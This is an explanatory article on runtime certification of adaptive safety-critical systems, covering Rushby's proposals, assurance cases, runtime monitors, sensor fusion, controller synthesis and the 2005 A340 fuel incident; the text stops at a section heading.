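# Runtime certification and models at runtime: systems that check their own safety assumptions in operation

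## What does certification decide, and why is an adaptive system hard to certify?

Certification is a judgement that deploying a given system in a given context does not pose unacceptable risk. For systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, authorities normally make this judgement before the system enters service, when they can examine the finished design. Runtime certification is a proposal for the system itself to supply part of the evidence while it operates. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, proposed it in two forms, "just-in-time certification" in 2007 and "runtime certification" in 2008. Other researchers in dependable systems then developed the idea using models at runtime, which are models of a system that the running system keeps and uses. The proposals would supplement approval before deployment, and Rushby (2008) expressly declined in *Runtime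 Certification* to argue that runtime methods should replace it.

### Claims, evidence and argument

Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, divides what a certifier judges into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state which adverse consequences are at issue and how much risk is tolerable. The evidence is the results of analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument explains why this evidence establishes the claims. Engineers can rarely assess harm directly, so they look for hazards, which ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, defines as potential sources of harm. Trapp and Schneider (2014) point out in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems* that a hazard usually leads to harm only when it coincides with a particular situation and mode of operation.

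The claims can be extremely demanding. For an airliner, the usual limit on the probability of a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby's 2007 paper gives a derivation of this figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, for a total of 100. If none of these is to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each must have a probability of roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing cannot establish a probability this low for software, where Rushby put the limit of accurate measurement at a failure probability of about 10⁻³. Beyond that limit, a certifier must rely on reasons for believing that the software is free of dangerous faults, and must therefore also decide how far to trust the process that produced those reasons.

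Traditionally, the certifier relies on a standard that prescribes the processes the developer must follow and the evidence the developer must deliver. One example is DO-178B, the 1992 guidelines for airborne software. It sorts software by the worst effect that its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, from Level A, the most critical, to Level E, which has no objectives. A joint American and European committee completed the current edition, DO-178C, in 2011. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes DO-178C as an update of DO-178B, not a rewrite. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) counts 71 objectives in DO-178C for the most critical software.

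The standards-based approach leaves the claims and the argument largely implicit. Level A software, for example, must undergo tests that achieve MC/DC coverage, in which every condition inside a decision in the code must be shown to affect the outcome independently. It is not clear whether this evidence is meant to support an argument for adequate testing, for high-quality requirements or for the absence of unintended functions. Some certification experts told Rushby that the real benefit lies in the requirements, because tests derived from requirements can reach such coverage only if the requirements are very detailed. When static analysis, which automatically examines code without running it, found significant numbers of anomalies in avionics software at Levels A and B, with no discernible difference in rate between the two, Rushby tentatively suggested that some suppliers use the same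 development process for both levels and merely add the extra tests for Level A. Without a written argument, it is hard to say which claims such a finding weakens.

The standards can still work. Rushby observed in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. Long experience can justify confidence in the prescribed methods when each new system resembles the last, but it justifies much less confidence when the system is of a new kind.

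The alternative is the assurance case, an explicit argument, supported by evidence, that stated claims about a system hold. When the claims concern safety, it is called a safety case. The approach began in the United Kingdom after inquiries into several petrochemical disasters, and it is attractive because the developer can fit the argument to the system. A simple argument of the kind Rushby discusses is that some element of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. The conclusion follows only if there is no other mode of operation. That there is none is an assumption, meaning a condition on the system or its surroundings that the safety argument needs in order to hold. In an example from Holloway and Graydon, the claim that all identified hazards have been eliminated rests on the assumption that all credible hazards have been identified.

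Holloway and Graydon also reconstructed the assurance case implicit in DO-178C. They found that it relies on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements, and that the reasoning from evidence to conclusion was hard to discern. A written argument is still not a proof, because its steps are mostly inductive. There is no generally agreed method for assessing inductive arguments, and Rushby warns that reviewers are prone to confirmation bias. But reviewers can find and question an assumption once it is written down, which matters because the assumptions are what cause trouble when a system changes.

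### Systems that change after approval

Whichever approach certifiers take, they assume that the system will not change and that its operating conditions have been anticipated. A safety certificate is usually valid for one specific configuration, so even a single change requires recertification. Trapp and Schneider report that in avionics, recertifying a system after a small change can cost as much as certifying the original, or more. Verification and certification already account for 60 to 70 per cent of development costs in that industry.

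A self-adaptive system changes its own structure or settings while running, in response to changes in itself or its surroundings. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, divide it into two parts, a managed system that delivers the basic service and a controller that adapts it. The controller commonly follows a loop that goes back to Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, an IBM proposal for computer systems that administrators would no longer have to configure and repair by hand. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe the four functions in the loop:

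- monitor the system and its environment;
- analyse whether the system is meeting its goals and, if it is not, evaluate the options for adaptation;
- plan the best of these adaptations;
- execute the plan.

All four functions draw on a shared store of knowledge. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) uses a drone as an example. The drone is the managed system. The managing software observes the drone's condition and environment, and may plan and carry out a landing if the mission can no longer go ahead safely. A certifier who examined only the drone flying its mission would miss the landing behaviour, on which safety then depends.

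An open adaptive system adapts itself and also connects during operation to systems that were unknown when it was designed. Schneider and Trapp (2018), in *B-space*, give the example of a farmer who couples a round baler from manufacturer A to a tractor from manufacturer B. The machines share a communication standard that lets the baler control the tractor's acceleration and steering. Each manufacturer has assured the safety of its own product, but nobody has analysed the hazards of the pair. The industry examines particular pairs of tractors and implements one by one, but doing this for every conceivable combination is not economically feasible. There is also no central integrator to take responsibility for the whole, because the farmer connects the machines and is not a safety expert.

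### Why not analyse every variant in advance?

Certification examines a fixed configuration in anticipated circumstances, but an adaptive system settles its configuration, partners or behaviour afterwards. Either the analysis must cover in advance every variant the system could become, or part of it must be done later. Another option is to forbid adaptation altogether. Trapp and Schneider noted in 2014 that many safety standards, including IEC 61508 for programmable devices, prohibited techniques such as dynamic reconfiguration. This avoids the problem but gives up the benefits of adaptation, including the ability to cope with damage or failure.

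The first obstacle to covering every variant is the number of variants. Rushby gives the example of components that can fail partially and keep running in a degraded manner. If each of n components has m kinds of degraded behaviour, their composition may have mⁿ combinations. With three kinds, ten components give 59,049 combinations and twenty give about 3.5 billion. This is an example of state explosion, and self-adaptation makes it worse because every component may also have several legitimate configurations.

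Good design can reduce the number of combinations to consider. Rushby suggested ranking degraded behaviours in levels, with normal operation at level 0 and worse behaviour at higher levels. The analysis would then have to show that each component delivers a guarantee at level i or better whenever its internal faults are at level i and every component it interacts with delivers guarantees at level i or better. Engineers could reason about levels instead of enumerating every combination, and cascading failures would stay within bounds. This solves part of the problem, but it presupposes that somebody has specified the levels and guarantees of all the components involved.

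Open systems may lack even that. *Towards the adoption of model-based engineering for the development of safety-critical systems* (2021) states that the configurations over such a system's lifetime are unknown and potentially infinite, whereas current safety analysis needs to know them beforehand. Faster computers could help analyse a very long list of configurations, but here the list isn't available. How much is unknown depends on the kind of system. Schneider and Trapp distinguish between closed and open ecosystems. In a closed ecosystem, such as agriculture, the industry can agree on common safety rules, and the ways in which a tractor and an implement may interact are known in the abstract. Much of the analysis can therefore still be done at design time, and only the concrete combination remains to be checked. In an open ecosystem, systems from different industries meet without any such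 preparation.

The remaining option is to do part of the analysis later. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) reaches this conclusion for robots that work beside people and learn new tasks by demonstration, and likewise presents runtime techniques as a complement to traditional certification. Cheng and colleagues argue that the later analysis is easier because many variables that are free at development time are bound at runtime, which keeps the state explosion manageable. The tractor that might have been attached to any of a thousand implements, for example, is by then attached to one. Rushby similarly argued that analysis at design time must cover all of a system's possible states, while a later analysis need cover only those reachable from the present state, and perhaps only a limited way ahead.

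A check during operation can also replace guesswork with measurement. Network delays, for instance, are easier to measure in the running system than to predict, and a designer who has to predict them must allow for the worst case. But a check during operation has less time and no human assessor. The farmer can leave the baler idle until the check is complete, but cars that coordinate their right of way at a crossroads, another of Schneider and Trapp's examples, cannot stop while software works out whether their coordination is safe.

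### Checking one run instead of all of them

Runtime verification is the clearest existing example of a later check with fewer cases. Software tools automatically build monitors from formally stated properties, and each monitor observes a running system and reports whether its property holds. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) compares this with model checking, an automatic technique that determines whether every possible run of a model satisfies a property. A monitor checks only the run it observes. In automata theory, model checking tests whether one set of sequences is contained in another, while monitoring tests whether a single sequence belongs to a set, which is often much easier. A monitor also needs no model of the system, so it can observe a component whose internal workings are unavailable.

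A limitation of monitoring is that it can check only the part of the run that has already happened. Suppose a device must not move before its initialisation is complete. This property becomes permanently false if the device moves first and permanently true if initialisation finishes first. Until one of these happens, the only correct verdict is "inconclusive", so Leucker and Schallhart use three truth values. If the property is instead that the device never exceeds a certain speed, a monitor can report a violation the moment it occurs, but observation alone can never establish that none will occur.

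A monitor that has a model of the system can sometimes draw conclusions that observation alone would not support. In an example from Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a system at some point produces either an error signal or a harmless one, and afterwards it can produce neither. Once the harmless signal has appeared, a monitor built with this model can conclude that no error will ever occur. That conclusion depends on the accuracy of the model, which someone must build and analyse before the system runs. Bollig therefore treats runtime verification as an application of offline analysis, not a substitute for it.

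## Which parts of certification could be done while the system runs?

A monitor performs one narrow check during operation, on a property that somebody chose beforehand. In *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby proposed moving much more of the certifier's analysis to the moment when a system's configuration or behaviour becomes fixed. Only automated calculations could move, because judgement has to stay with humans. He developed the idea through cases that progress from a program that checks a file to a system that works out its own behaviour and proves that behaviour safe.

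### Checking a configuration, then a protocol

Modern aircraft run many functions on shared computers, which is called integrated modular avionics. An operating-system kernel divides each computer into partitions so that a fault in one function cannot corrupt another. A configuration file determines how many partitions the kernel creates, how much memory and processor time each one gets, which software it loads and which partitions may communicate. In a talk on the proposal, Rushby compared a certified kernel of about 15,000 lines of code with a configuration of 50,000 lines of XML, a structured text format. The configuration file may not exist when certifiers approve the kernel.

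An error in this file is dangerous because it can affect many functions at once. Testing is a poor defence because there can be a great many configurations, and an individual aircraft may configure itself only once, at installation. If there were only one configuration, a certifier would simply compare its attributes with the requirements. Rushby suggested that a program could make this comparison when the file loads. The program would still work from requirements or a model, as a certifier does, but it would have to check only the configuration about to be installed. It could detect, for example, that the partitions' time allowances add up to more than the processor can supply, but not that a requirement was missing.

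Another case is a software function that has no safety role of its own but uses a resource that does. The function must follow a protocol so that it never leaves the resource in an inconsistent state. Engineers could prove at design time that it follows the protocol in every run. The just-in-time alternative is to generate a monitor from the protocol model and have it block any interaction that would break the rules. Rushby considered this equally trustworthy, because the tools that generate monitors use much the same techniques as the tools that produce proofs. However, a proof establishes that the function never breaks the protocol, while a monitor only stops violations from reaching the resource, and a function that it blocks may be unable to finish its work.

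Engineers usually generate such monitors at design time, which may be too early for a system that learns. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* applies Rushby's proposal to robots that learn tasks by demonstration. It describes an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum after watching a person do it. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the person's because it had a different structure and gripped the pendulum differently. A safety assessment of the demonstration might therefore not hold for the task as learned. The paper raises the possibility of attaching safety requirements to models of the task's physics and generating a monitor from them once the task is known. A robot that learned by reinforcement would need protection even earlier, because it would find out which actions are undesirable partly by performing them.

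### Components that publish models of themselves

Both checks rely on requirements that someone wrote for a particular component. In a conventional design, the programmer of a message sender knows how the receiver will respond and writes the sender accordingly. This is not possible when components first connect during operation, so Rushby proposed that each component publish a model, a formal description of how it behaves and what it requires for safe operation. Other components could use the model to check an interaction or generate a monitor for it, and perhaps to generate an adapter if their protocols did not match. Limited forms of this existed in 2007. For example, web services could already be combined automatically using their published descriptions, but these covered little more than data formats and vocabulary, which is not enough for a safety argument.

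A component's model has to change when the component does. A component that has lost part of its function should publish a weaker model, with fewer or looser guarantees, so that other components can adjust. Rushby found a precedent in research on aircraft collision alerts. Systems that rely on radar alone give false alarms because they lack information about the other aircraft's planned path. If they had access to its flight plan, or even its current autopilot settings, they could respond to what it is about to do.

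The obvious danger is that a component publishes a false model. Rushby expected authentication to deal with an enemy aircraft that files a false flight plan, but authentication does not help when a genuine component is broken. One remedy he offered is to trust only components that certifiers have found to have enough internal redundancy to publish accurate models as they degrade and to fail cleanly in the end. The other is to compare the models of several redundant components, for which he could draw on existing mathematics about sensors.

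### Combining sensors when some may be wrong

A sensor can publish a very simple model of what it measures, an interval that contains the true value as long as the sensor is working. It can narrow the interval when conditions are good, widen it when they are poor, and publish an infinite interval to signal that it has failed. A faulty sensor may publish an interval that does not contain the true value. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a rule for combining the intervals despite such faults.

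If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of their intervals. Marzullo's rule finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f intervals, and returns the range between them. Suppose three sensors publish [230, 240], [235, 245] and [300, 310], and at most one is faulty. The true value must then lie in at least two intervals. The smallest value that does is 235 and the largest is 240, so the rule returns [235, 240], which is narrower than any of the three readings. The third interval does not overlap this range, so the third sensor must be faulty.

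*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) uses a theorem prover to confirm that the combined interval contains the true value whenever at most f of the n sensors are faulty, for any f smaller than n. Rushby's 2007 paper gives 2f + 1 as the number of sensors needed to tolerate f faulty ones, but the extra sensors keep the interval narrow enough to be useful. If half or more of the sensors are faulty, the combined interval can be wider than every individual sensor's interval. With 2f + 1 sensors, it is no wider than some sensor's interval, although that sensor may be faulty.

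For example, if the faulty sensor had published [0, 1000] instead, every value between 230 and 245 would lie in at least two intervals. The result would be [230, 245], which contains the true value but is wider than either working sensor's interval. With a fourth sensor that reads [232, 242], the value must lie in at least three intervals, so the result narrows to [232, 242]. Marzullo proved that a working sensor is guaranteed to limit the width of the result only if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, so tolerating one fault of this kind takes at least four sensors.

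The result can also jump. Suppose the faulty sensor in the original example drifts down from [300, 310]. At [246, 256], the combined interval is still [235, 240]. At [245, 255], the faulty interval shares the value 245 with the second sensor's, so the result widens at once to [235, 245], and the system can no longer tell whether the first or the third sensor is at fault. Rushby warned that a jump like this could pass through the control software to the machinery and even make it unsafe. He preferred a later rule that takes the (f + 1)th largest lower bound and the (f + 1)th smallest upper bound. This rule gives [235, 245] in both situations, which avoids the jump but loses some precision.

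Both rules depend on the limit f, which is an assumption in the sense used for safety arguments. If two of the three sensors fail in the same way and report [300, 310] and [302, 312] while the third correctly reports [230, 240], Marzullo's rule returns [302, 310], and the working sensor appears to be the faulty one. The three readings alone would not reveal the mistake. Marzullo therefore required sensors that fail independently, and the designer has to justify that independence before the system runs.

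Engineers must also reconsider the safety requirements when they use intervals. In one of Marzullo's examples, a relief valve must be open whenever the pressure in a vessel exceeds a limit. If the control program has only a range of possible pressures, someone must decide whether the valve should open when any value in the range exceeds the limit, or only when all of them do. The first rule prevents an explosion, but sometimes opens the valve unnecessarily. If a catalyst must enter the vessel only above a minimum pressure, the safe rule is the opposite one, which requires every value in the range to exceed the minimum. A program can apply such a rule during operation, but choosing the rule requires knowing which error is dangerous.

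### Working out safe behaviour as a game

In the steps so far, the components have behaved as their designers intended, and the software has only checked them or combined their outputs. Rushby's most ambitious step was to have a component work out its own behaviour from the models that other components publish. This is controller synthesis, an established technique in control theory. It starts with a model T of the plant (the machinery under control and whatever acts on it) and a property P that must always hold. The task is to construct a controller R such that R and T running together satisfy P, written R‖T ⊨ P.

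The problem is a game because the controller must succeed whatever the plant does. A state is winning if P holds in it and, for every move the plant can make, the controller has a reply that leads to another winning state. A state can therefore satisfy P without being winning. For example, a car following another too closely has not hit it, but if the car in front brakes hard enough, the driver behind cannot prevent a collision. To find the winning states, an algorithm can start with all the states that satisfy P and discard those from which the plant has a move that the controller cannot answer within the remaining set. It repeats this until no such states remain. A controller that always stays within the remaining set is safe, as far as the model is accurate.

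Checking behaviour is a smaller step than synthesising it, and the same software might do either. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, gave the example of automated planning, where a formal tool could check another program's plans or generate its own. In fault diagnosis, the tool could likewise check a proposed repair or devise one. Rushby thought adaptive flight control was harder, because a model of an aircraft must combine discrete modes with continuous equations of motion.

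The last element is a certificate, meaning a proof that a separate program can check. Some theorem provers produce one along with their answer. Rushby imagined synthesis software that did the same, so that the system would create each new behaviour together with evidence of its safety, and he reserved the name "just-in-time certification" for this. The large and complicated search program would then no longer have to be free of errors, because if it produced a bad controller, the proof would fail in a checker that could be much smaller and easier to verify. The check would still depend on the model of the plant being correct.

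### Would a later verdict be more credible?

Rushby defended the proposal with a short argument, which can be set out as follows:

1. Certifiers already trust automated verification tools to analyse safety at design time.
2. At design time the tools must cover every state the system might ever reach, while in operation they need cover only the states reachable from the present one, and perhaps only a limited way ahead.
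3. Therefore the tools' verdict in operation could be more credible than their verdict at design time.

The first premise needs a qualification, because certifiers trust such tools only as part of a larger case. Rushby himself wanted formal analysis to be one part of a "multi-legged" argument that also included testing and reviews. The running system can therefore take over the analysis but not the reviewers' part of the argument. An analysis may show that a program never divides by zero, but the analysis could be flawed, so he expressed the result as a degree of confidence that the property always holds.

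An example earlier in the same paper shows what reviewers contribute. A thrust reverser has doors that redirect a jet engine's exhaust to slow the aircraft. If the engine delivers more than idle thrust while the doors are unlatched, it can blow them off, so the reverser's controller must be able to request idle thrust from the engine's controller. This requirement comes from knowing about engines and doors, and nobody could discover it by studying the data that the two programs exchange. If the published models leave out the doors, a tool will approve the combination without detecting the hazard. In a later workshop talk, *Automated Integration Of Potentially Hazardous Open Systems*, Rushby accepted that automated search does not replace this kind of expertise. The experts would build the models instead of carrying out each analysis themselves.

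The second premise is the strongest part of the argument, and simple arithmetic supports it. Twenty components with three modes each can form about 3.5 billion combinations. If the present combination is known, only 41 combinations lie within one change of mode, counting the present one, and only 801 lie within two. The number grows quickly with each further change, but analysing a short way ahead takes little computation. Cheng and colleagues similarly have in mind analysing the current state and possibly several neighbouring ones.

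The sensor example shows that a system may be able to measure its present state only within limits. The analysis then has to start from every state that fits the readings. Looking only a short way ahead can also miss a danger. In the example of the two cars, a search that stops one second ahead may find no collision even though one has already become unavoidable. The analysis therefore has to end in a state from which the system is known to have a safe way out, and establishing that has to be done at design time.

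Computing time is a further limit that the argument leaves out. A difficult proof can run overnight at design time, but in operation the answer may come too late to be useful, and Rushby called the computation needed for synthesis "formidable". He suggested "anytime" methods, which have a usable answer ready whenever time runs out. A system might choose among strategies that engineers prepared in advance, or begin with a safe default and search for improvements until it has to act. Another compromise had proved effective in robot planning, where the robot makes a simple plan that assumes its surroundings will cooperate, monitors the plan's execution and plans again if they do not. In the first two methods, safety depends on something that engineers verified beforehand, and the computation in operation mainly improves performance.

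The conclusion also depends on the published models. Rushby stated that these, or the methods of constructing them, need analysis at design time, and said in his talk that certification "examines the models, trusts the synthesis". Engineers would have to show that each component's model matches its actual behaviour, given its assumptions about the others. They would also have to show that the models of interacting components are consistent with one another and together satisfy the safety claims.

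This division of labour is reasonable for a system with a known set of components. It is less satisfactory for a tractor that may be connected to an implement designed after the tractor was approved, because engineers cannot examine the two machines' models together in advance. They could examine only the rules manufacturers use to build such models, and would have to rely on every manufacturer to follow them. The later verdict can therefore be more credible about what will happen next according to the models, but it does not make the models themselves more credible. Cheng and colleagues similarly concluded that, for adaptive systems in general, a substantial part of assurance will always take place during development.

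### What became of the proposal

The paper won the best paper award at the conference where Rushby presented it. The National Science Foundation (2007) then supported work on just-in-time certification at SRI with $250,000 over five years, and a three-year NASA project on adaptive aircraft control began in January 2008. In the talk that introduced the NASA project, Rushby described an ambitious version of the idea, controller synthesis, and a modest one, monitoring the assumptions on which a system's safety case depends. He developed the modest version in *Runtime Certification*.

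Seven years after the first paper, Trapp and Schneider judged that the work remained "on a rather conceptual level", whereas methods for certifying systems in modules were already quite mature and in some cases proven in use. The judgement seems fair. Rushby had called his paper "a call and a manifesto", and it describes no system that certifies itself, although some of its ingredients, such as monitor generation and the sensor rule, already existed. Trapp and Schneider also doubted that his approach would give a running system much freedom. As they read it, the system could mainly repeat checks that engineers had defined in advance, and would not devise new ones. They still considered the work very important for open adaptive systems, and built their own framework on its central idea of doing parts of safety assurance while the system runs.

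*Trustworthy Self-Integrating Systems* (Rushby, 2016) considers a pump that gives a hospital patient a painkiller at the press of a button. The pump has conservative built-in limits to prevent overdoses, so some patients remain in pain unnecessarily. A pulse oximeter attached to the same patient gives a more specific warning of an overdose, and an application could use its readings to adjust the limits. If the application blocks button presses when an overdose is near, a lost connection removes the protection. If the application must instead approve each press, a lost connection may leave the patient in pain but does not cause an overdose.

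Rushby proposed that theorem-proving software should build the connecting parts when such devices first join. A human supplies a template, such as Ax + By < C, where x and y are program variables, and the software searches for values of A, B and C that work in every case. It guesses a set of values and tries to verify them. If verification fails, it produces a counterexample, a case in which the guess does not work, which also rules out many other guesses. Solving such problems probably takes exponential time in the worst case, but by 2016 solvers often handled realistic examples with thousands of variables in a fraction of a second. Rushby therefore thought "a modest but useful class" of such systems was within reach. He also questioned whether "at runtime" was the right name, since much of the analysis would take place when the devices connect. This makes deadlines easier to meet, at least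 for devices that can wait for the analysis to finish before they start working together.

Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, credit Rushby as one of the first to propose using safety contracts, which pair a component's guarantees with its demands on others, for monitoring in operation. They report that safety engineers increasingly accept runtime assurance as a promising approach, and that standardisation groups have begun to discuss it. They describe just-in-time certification as still focused on single systems, and say the next step is certificates that separately built systems can combine when they connect. This slightly understates what Rushby proposed in the 2007 paper, in which components that first meet during operation exchange models of themselves. But Rushby had not specified what those models should contain or how one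 manufacturer's component would evaluate another's.

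## How does a safety argument tell a running system what to check?

In runtime certification, Rushby's more modest proposal, engineers still write the safety argument before deployment, and monitors check parts of it during operation. Engineers had long used monitors to detect errors. According to Rushby, the main novelty of *Runtime Certification* was that it took the monitored properties from the assurance case.

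### Control after unforeseen damage

The motive came from accidents in which pilots lost control of the aircraft. *Aircraft Loss-of-Control*, a NASA analysis by Belcastro, ranks loss of control among the largest contributors to fatal aircraft accidents worldwide. *How Past Loss of Control Accidents May Inform Safety Cases*, by Holloway and Johnson, describes one such accident, United Airlines Flight 232. In 1989 the DC-10's tail engine broke apart in flight, and the debris overwhelmed the protection designers had given the hydraulic systems. The pilots lost all normal flight controls. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the aircraft crashed on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 185 survived the crash, although one died a month later. When other pilots attempted the same landing in a simulator, their success depended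 largely on chance.

An adaptive controller might do better, because it could adjust to how the damaged aircraft responds. Some adaptive controllers only tune parameters within a fixed model of the aircraft, while others, such as neural networks, learn without a model. In *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, Rushby pointed out that such software must work correctly in a rare, unanticipated emergency and must not introduce malfunctions. He thought it unproductive to apply DO-178B to a neural network as if it were ordinary software. Because part of the design now happens in flight, he proposed doing part of the assurance in flight too.

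In such an emergency, monitors would help to detect that the aircraft had left the circumstances its designers assumed, and would check that the attempted recovery did not violate essential safety properties. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argued that monitors derived from a safety case could be a certifiable way to decide when to enter an adaptive mode. The adaptive software would then have no control over the aircraft on an ordinary flight.

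### Turning doubts into assumptions

Supporters of assurance cases often analyse arguments with a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which an adverb such as "presumably" or "possibly" indicates the strength of a claim. Rushby objected that theorem provers and model checkers cannot work with such adverbs. He also thought that doubt in certification differs from doubt in ethics or aesthetics, where reasonable people may disagree even when they know all the facts. Certifiers are in doubt because they do not know some fact about the system or its surroundings. They can therefore write each doubt down as an assumption, and the assurance case then consists of theorems of the form

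A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, S is the system or its design, and R is the requirement or claim. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from everything to its left. Such a theorem proves that the system meets R if all the assumptions are true, not that the system is safe. If an assumption is false, R may still hold, but the theorem is no longer a reason to believe it.

Suppose that a driverless cart carries goods around a warehouse and that R is the claim that it never hits anyone. Under the design S, the cart brakes as soon as its sensor detects a person ahead. The proof might need three assumptions:

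- A₁: the cart carries at most 200 kg, the heaviest load with which it can stop within four metres;
- A₂: the sensor detects everyone in the cart's path before they are within four metres;
- A₃: nobody steps into the cart's path less than four metres ahead.

A weighing device can check A₁ continuously. The cart cannot check A₂ by itself, because a person the sensor misses won't appear in the monitor's data either. A₃ concerns what people will do next, so a monitor could report a violation only when someone was already too close. Engineers would have to support A₂ with sensor tests and A₃ with something like barriers along the route.

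In a talk on the proposal, Rushby listed four grounds for accepting an assumption: a separate argument supports it, all the system tests succeeded, no failed test implicated it, or a monitor checks it at runtime. Engineers can also ask what would make the assumption false and what would happen then, as they already do for component failures. For the cart, monitoring covers only one of the three assumptions.

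A violated assumption does not always mean danger. A cart loaded with 250 kg can travel down an empty aisle without incident. Rushby remarked that a sharper analysis could have refined the assurance case in such situations. For example, engineers might be able to prove that 250 kg is safe at half speed, and the monitor would then check load and speed together. Depending on how serious the violation is, the system might log it and wait for clearer signs of trouble, or begin a repair at once.

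### Departures from what happened in testing

Some assumptions are impractical to monitor, such as a limit on how many components are faulty, because a system cannot always detect which ones are. The software on a Boeing 777 that temporarily went out of control near Perth in 2005 relied on the assumption that at most one accelerometer was faulty, but two were. Other assumptions never appear in the safety case because nobody has noticed them. Rushby therefore proposed a second kind of monitor, which looks for anomalies by checking whether the software is behaving as it normally does.

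Anomaly monitoring comes from computer security, where researchers developed it to detect intruders and later viruses. It needs a record of normal behaviour. A simple record lists every pair of checkpoints that the program has passed one directly after the other. If the program has only followed the sequences A, B, C and D, B, E, the list contains AB, BC, DB and BE. A step from C to D would raise an alarm. The sequence A, B, E would not, although it has never occurred, because both of its pairs are on the list. More elaborate records describe whole execution paths or invariants, which are conditions that always hold at a particular point in the program.

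Security researchers often derive the record by analysing the program's code. This works because a virus changes the program, so its behaviour no longer matches the record. But when a certified system goes wrong, the program has not changed. Any bug or false assumption was already in the code, so a record derived from the code would include the faulty behaviour as normal. Rushby therefore wanted to derive the record from the program's behaviour during testing. Developers would have found and fixed any faulty behaviour in a test, so it should not be in the record. Critical software is also tested very thoroughly, so the record should be fairly complete. A tool called Daikon could already infer invariants from test runs.

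The method depends on developers noticing errors in their tests, since any error they overlooked would enter the record too. An alarm may also mean either that the program has failed or only that it has met an untested situation. Where the latter is more likely, Rushby suggested logging the anomaly instead of starting a repair, and using the logs to find gaps in the tests. This uncertainty is a particular problem after unforeseen damage, when much of what the software does may lie outside the record. An anomaly monitor could then confirm that the circumstances were new, but it could not distinguish a good recovery from a bad one.

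### Why monitor the system instead of its parts?

Monitors for assumptions and anomalies give early warning. Rushby expected monitors for safety properties to indicate trouble more definitely, provided the properties came from a suitable source. He saw little benefit in taking them from the detailed requirements of individual software units. Developers of the most critical aircraft software already test the code rigorously against these requirements, and the software nearly always meets them. A monitor for them might also fail to raise an alarm in an emergency, because every unit may meet its requirements while the aircraft is in danger if the requirements are wrong or the units interact badly.

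DO-178B is little help in finding better properties to monitor, because it takes the requirements as given. The engineers who analyse hazards for the whole aircraft are a better source, because they already work out which failures would be dangerous and how these could arise. Rushby thought that modest changes to current practice would let them express their results as formal safety claims, which monitors could then check directly.

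### The A340 fuel emergency of 2005

Rushby's main example was an Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in two of its tanks on a flight from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Each of its four engines drew fuel from its own inner tank, and two computers controlled the transfer of fuel from the other tanks to the inner ones. Each computer calculated a health level from its own faults. The healthier one became the master, and only the master commanded the pumps and valves.

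According to the *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007) by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), automatic fuel transfers stopped at 19:34 Universal Time, about three hours after take-off. This was probably because the master computer's outputs had failed, so its commands no longer reached the pumps and valves, and its warnings no longer reached the crew. The other computer did not take over, possibly because earlier faults had given it an even lower health level. Almost eight hours later, engine 1 lost power with more than 25,000 kg of fuel still on board. Engine 4 then began to fail too, but recovered when the commander opened valves that let the engines share fuel. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

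Rushby's account differs slightly from the AAIB's. He wrote that two engines had flamed out, and he treated the master's inability to send data as an established fault. The AAIB had to infer that fault, because both computers passed their tests after the flight and each had overwritten all but its last eight fault records.

Monitoring the low-level requirements would not have revealed the problem, which Rushby traced to faulty requirements. Both computers correctly calculated which valves should open. They also recorded that pumps and valves had not responded, but the resulting warnings depended on the master computer's outputs, which had failed.

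An assumption monitor could have helped if the safety case had stated that the master can always command the pumps and valves. The monitor could have compared the master's intended commands with the valves' actual positions and detected a violation by 19:41, when inner tank 1 first needed fuel and its valve stayed shut. But somebody would have had to identify the assumption first. The method for choosing the master allowed a computer with failed outputs to remain master, which suggests that nobody had fully considered this case. The AAIB recommended that Airbus change the method.

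The computers normally kept inner tank 1 between 17,200 and 18,200 kg until the centre tank was empty. An anomaly monitor with a record of fuel levels from tests could easily have detected a much lower level while the centre tank still held fuel. A record of the software's internal steps might have been less useful, because tests of how the software handles a stuck valve would have made those steps look normal. The crew might also have ignored the alarm. Pilots of this type of aircraft could expect a fault message from the fuel computers on about half of their flights, and the messages had become so routine that crews largely disregarded them after resetting the computer.

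The most direct safety property to check is that each tank feeding an engine contains enough fuel, and the aircraft already had two monitors for it. The master fuel computer should have warned the crew when inner tank 1 fell to 1,000 kg, half an hour before engine 1 lost power. Separate electronics also measured the level and would have signalled at between 704 and 840 kg. However, the aircraft's warning computers ignored this back-up signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and one of them was still sending data. As well as monitoring the right property, the aircraft needed a way to warn the crew that did not depend on the fuel computers. The AAIB recommended that regulators require an independent low-fuel warning on large aeroplanes. European rules already required one on helicopters and smaller aeroplanes.

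### Giving "eventually" a deadline

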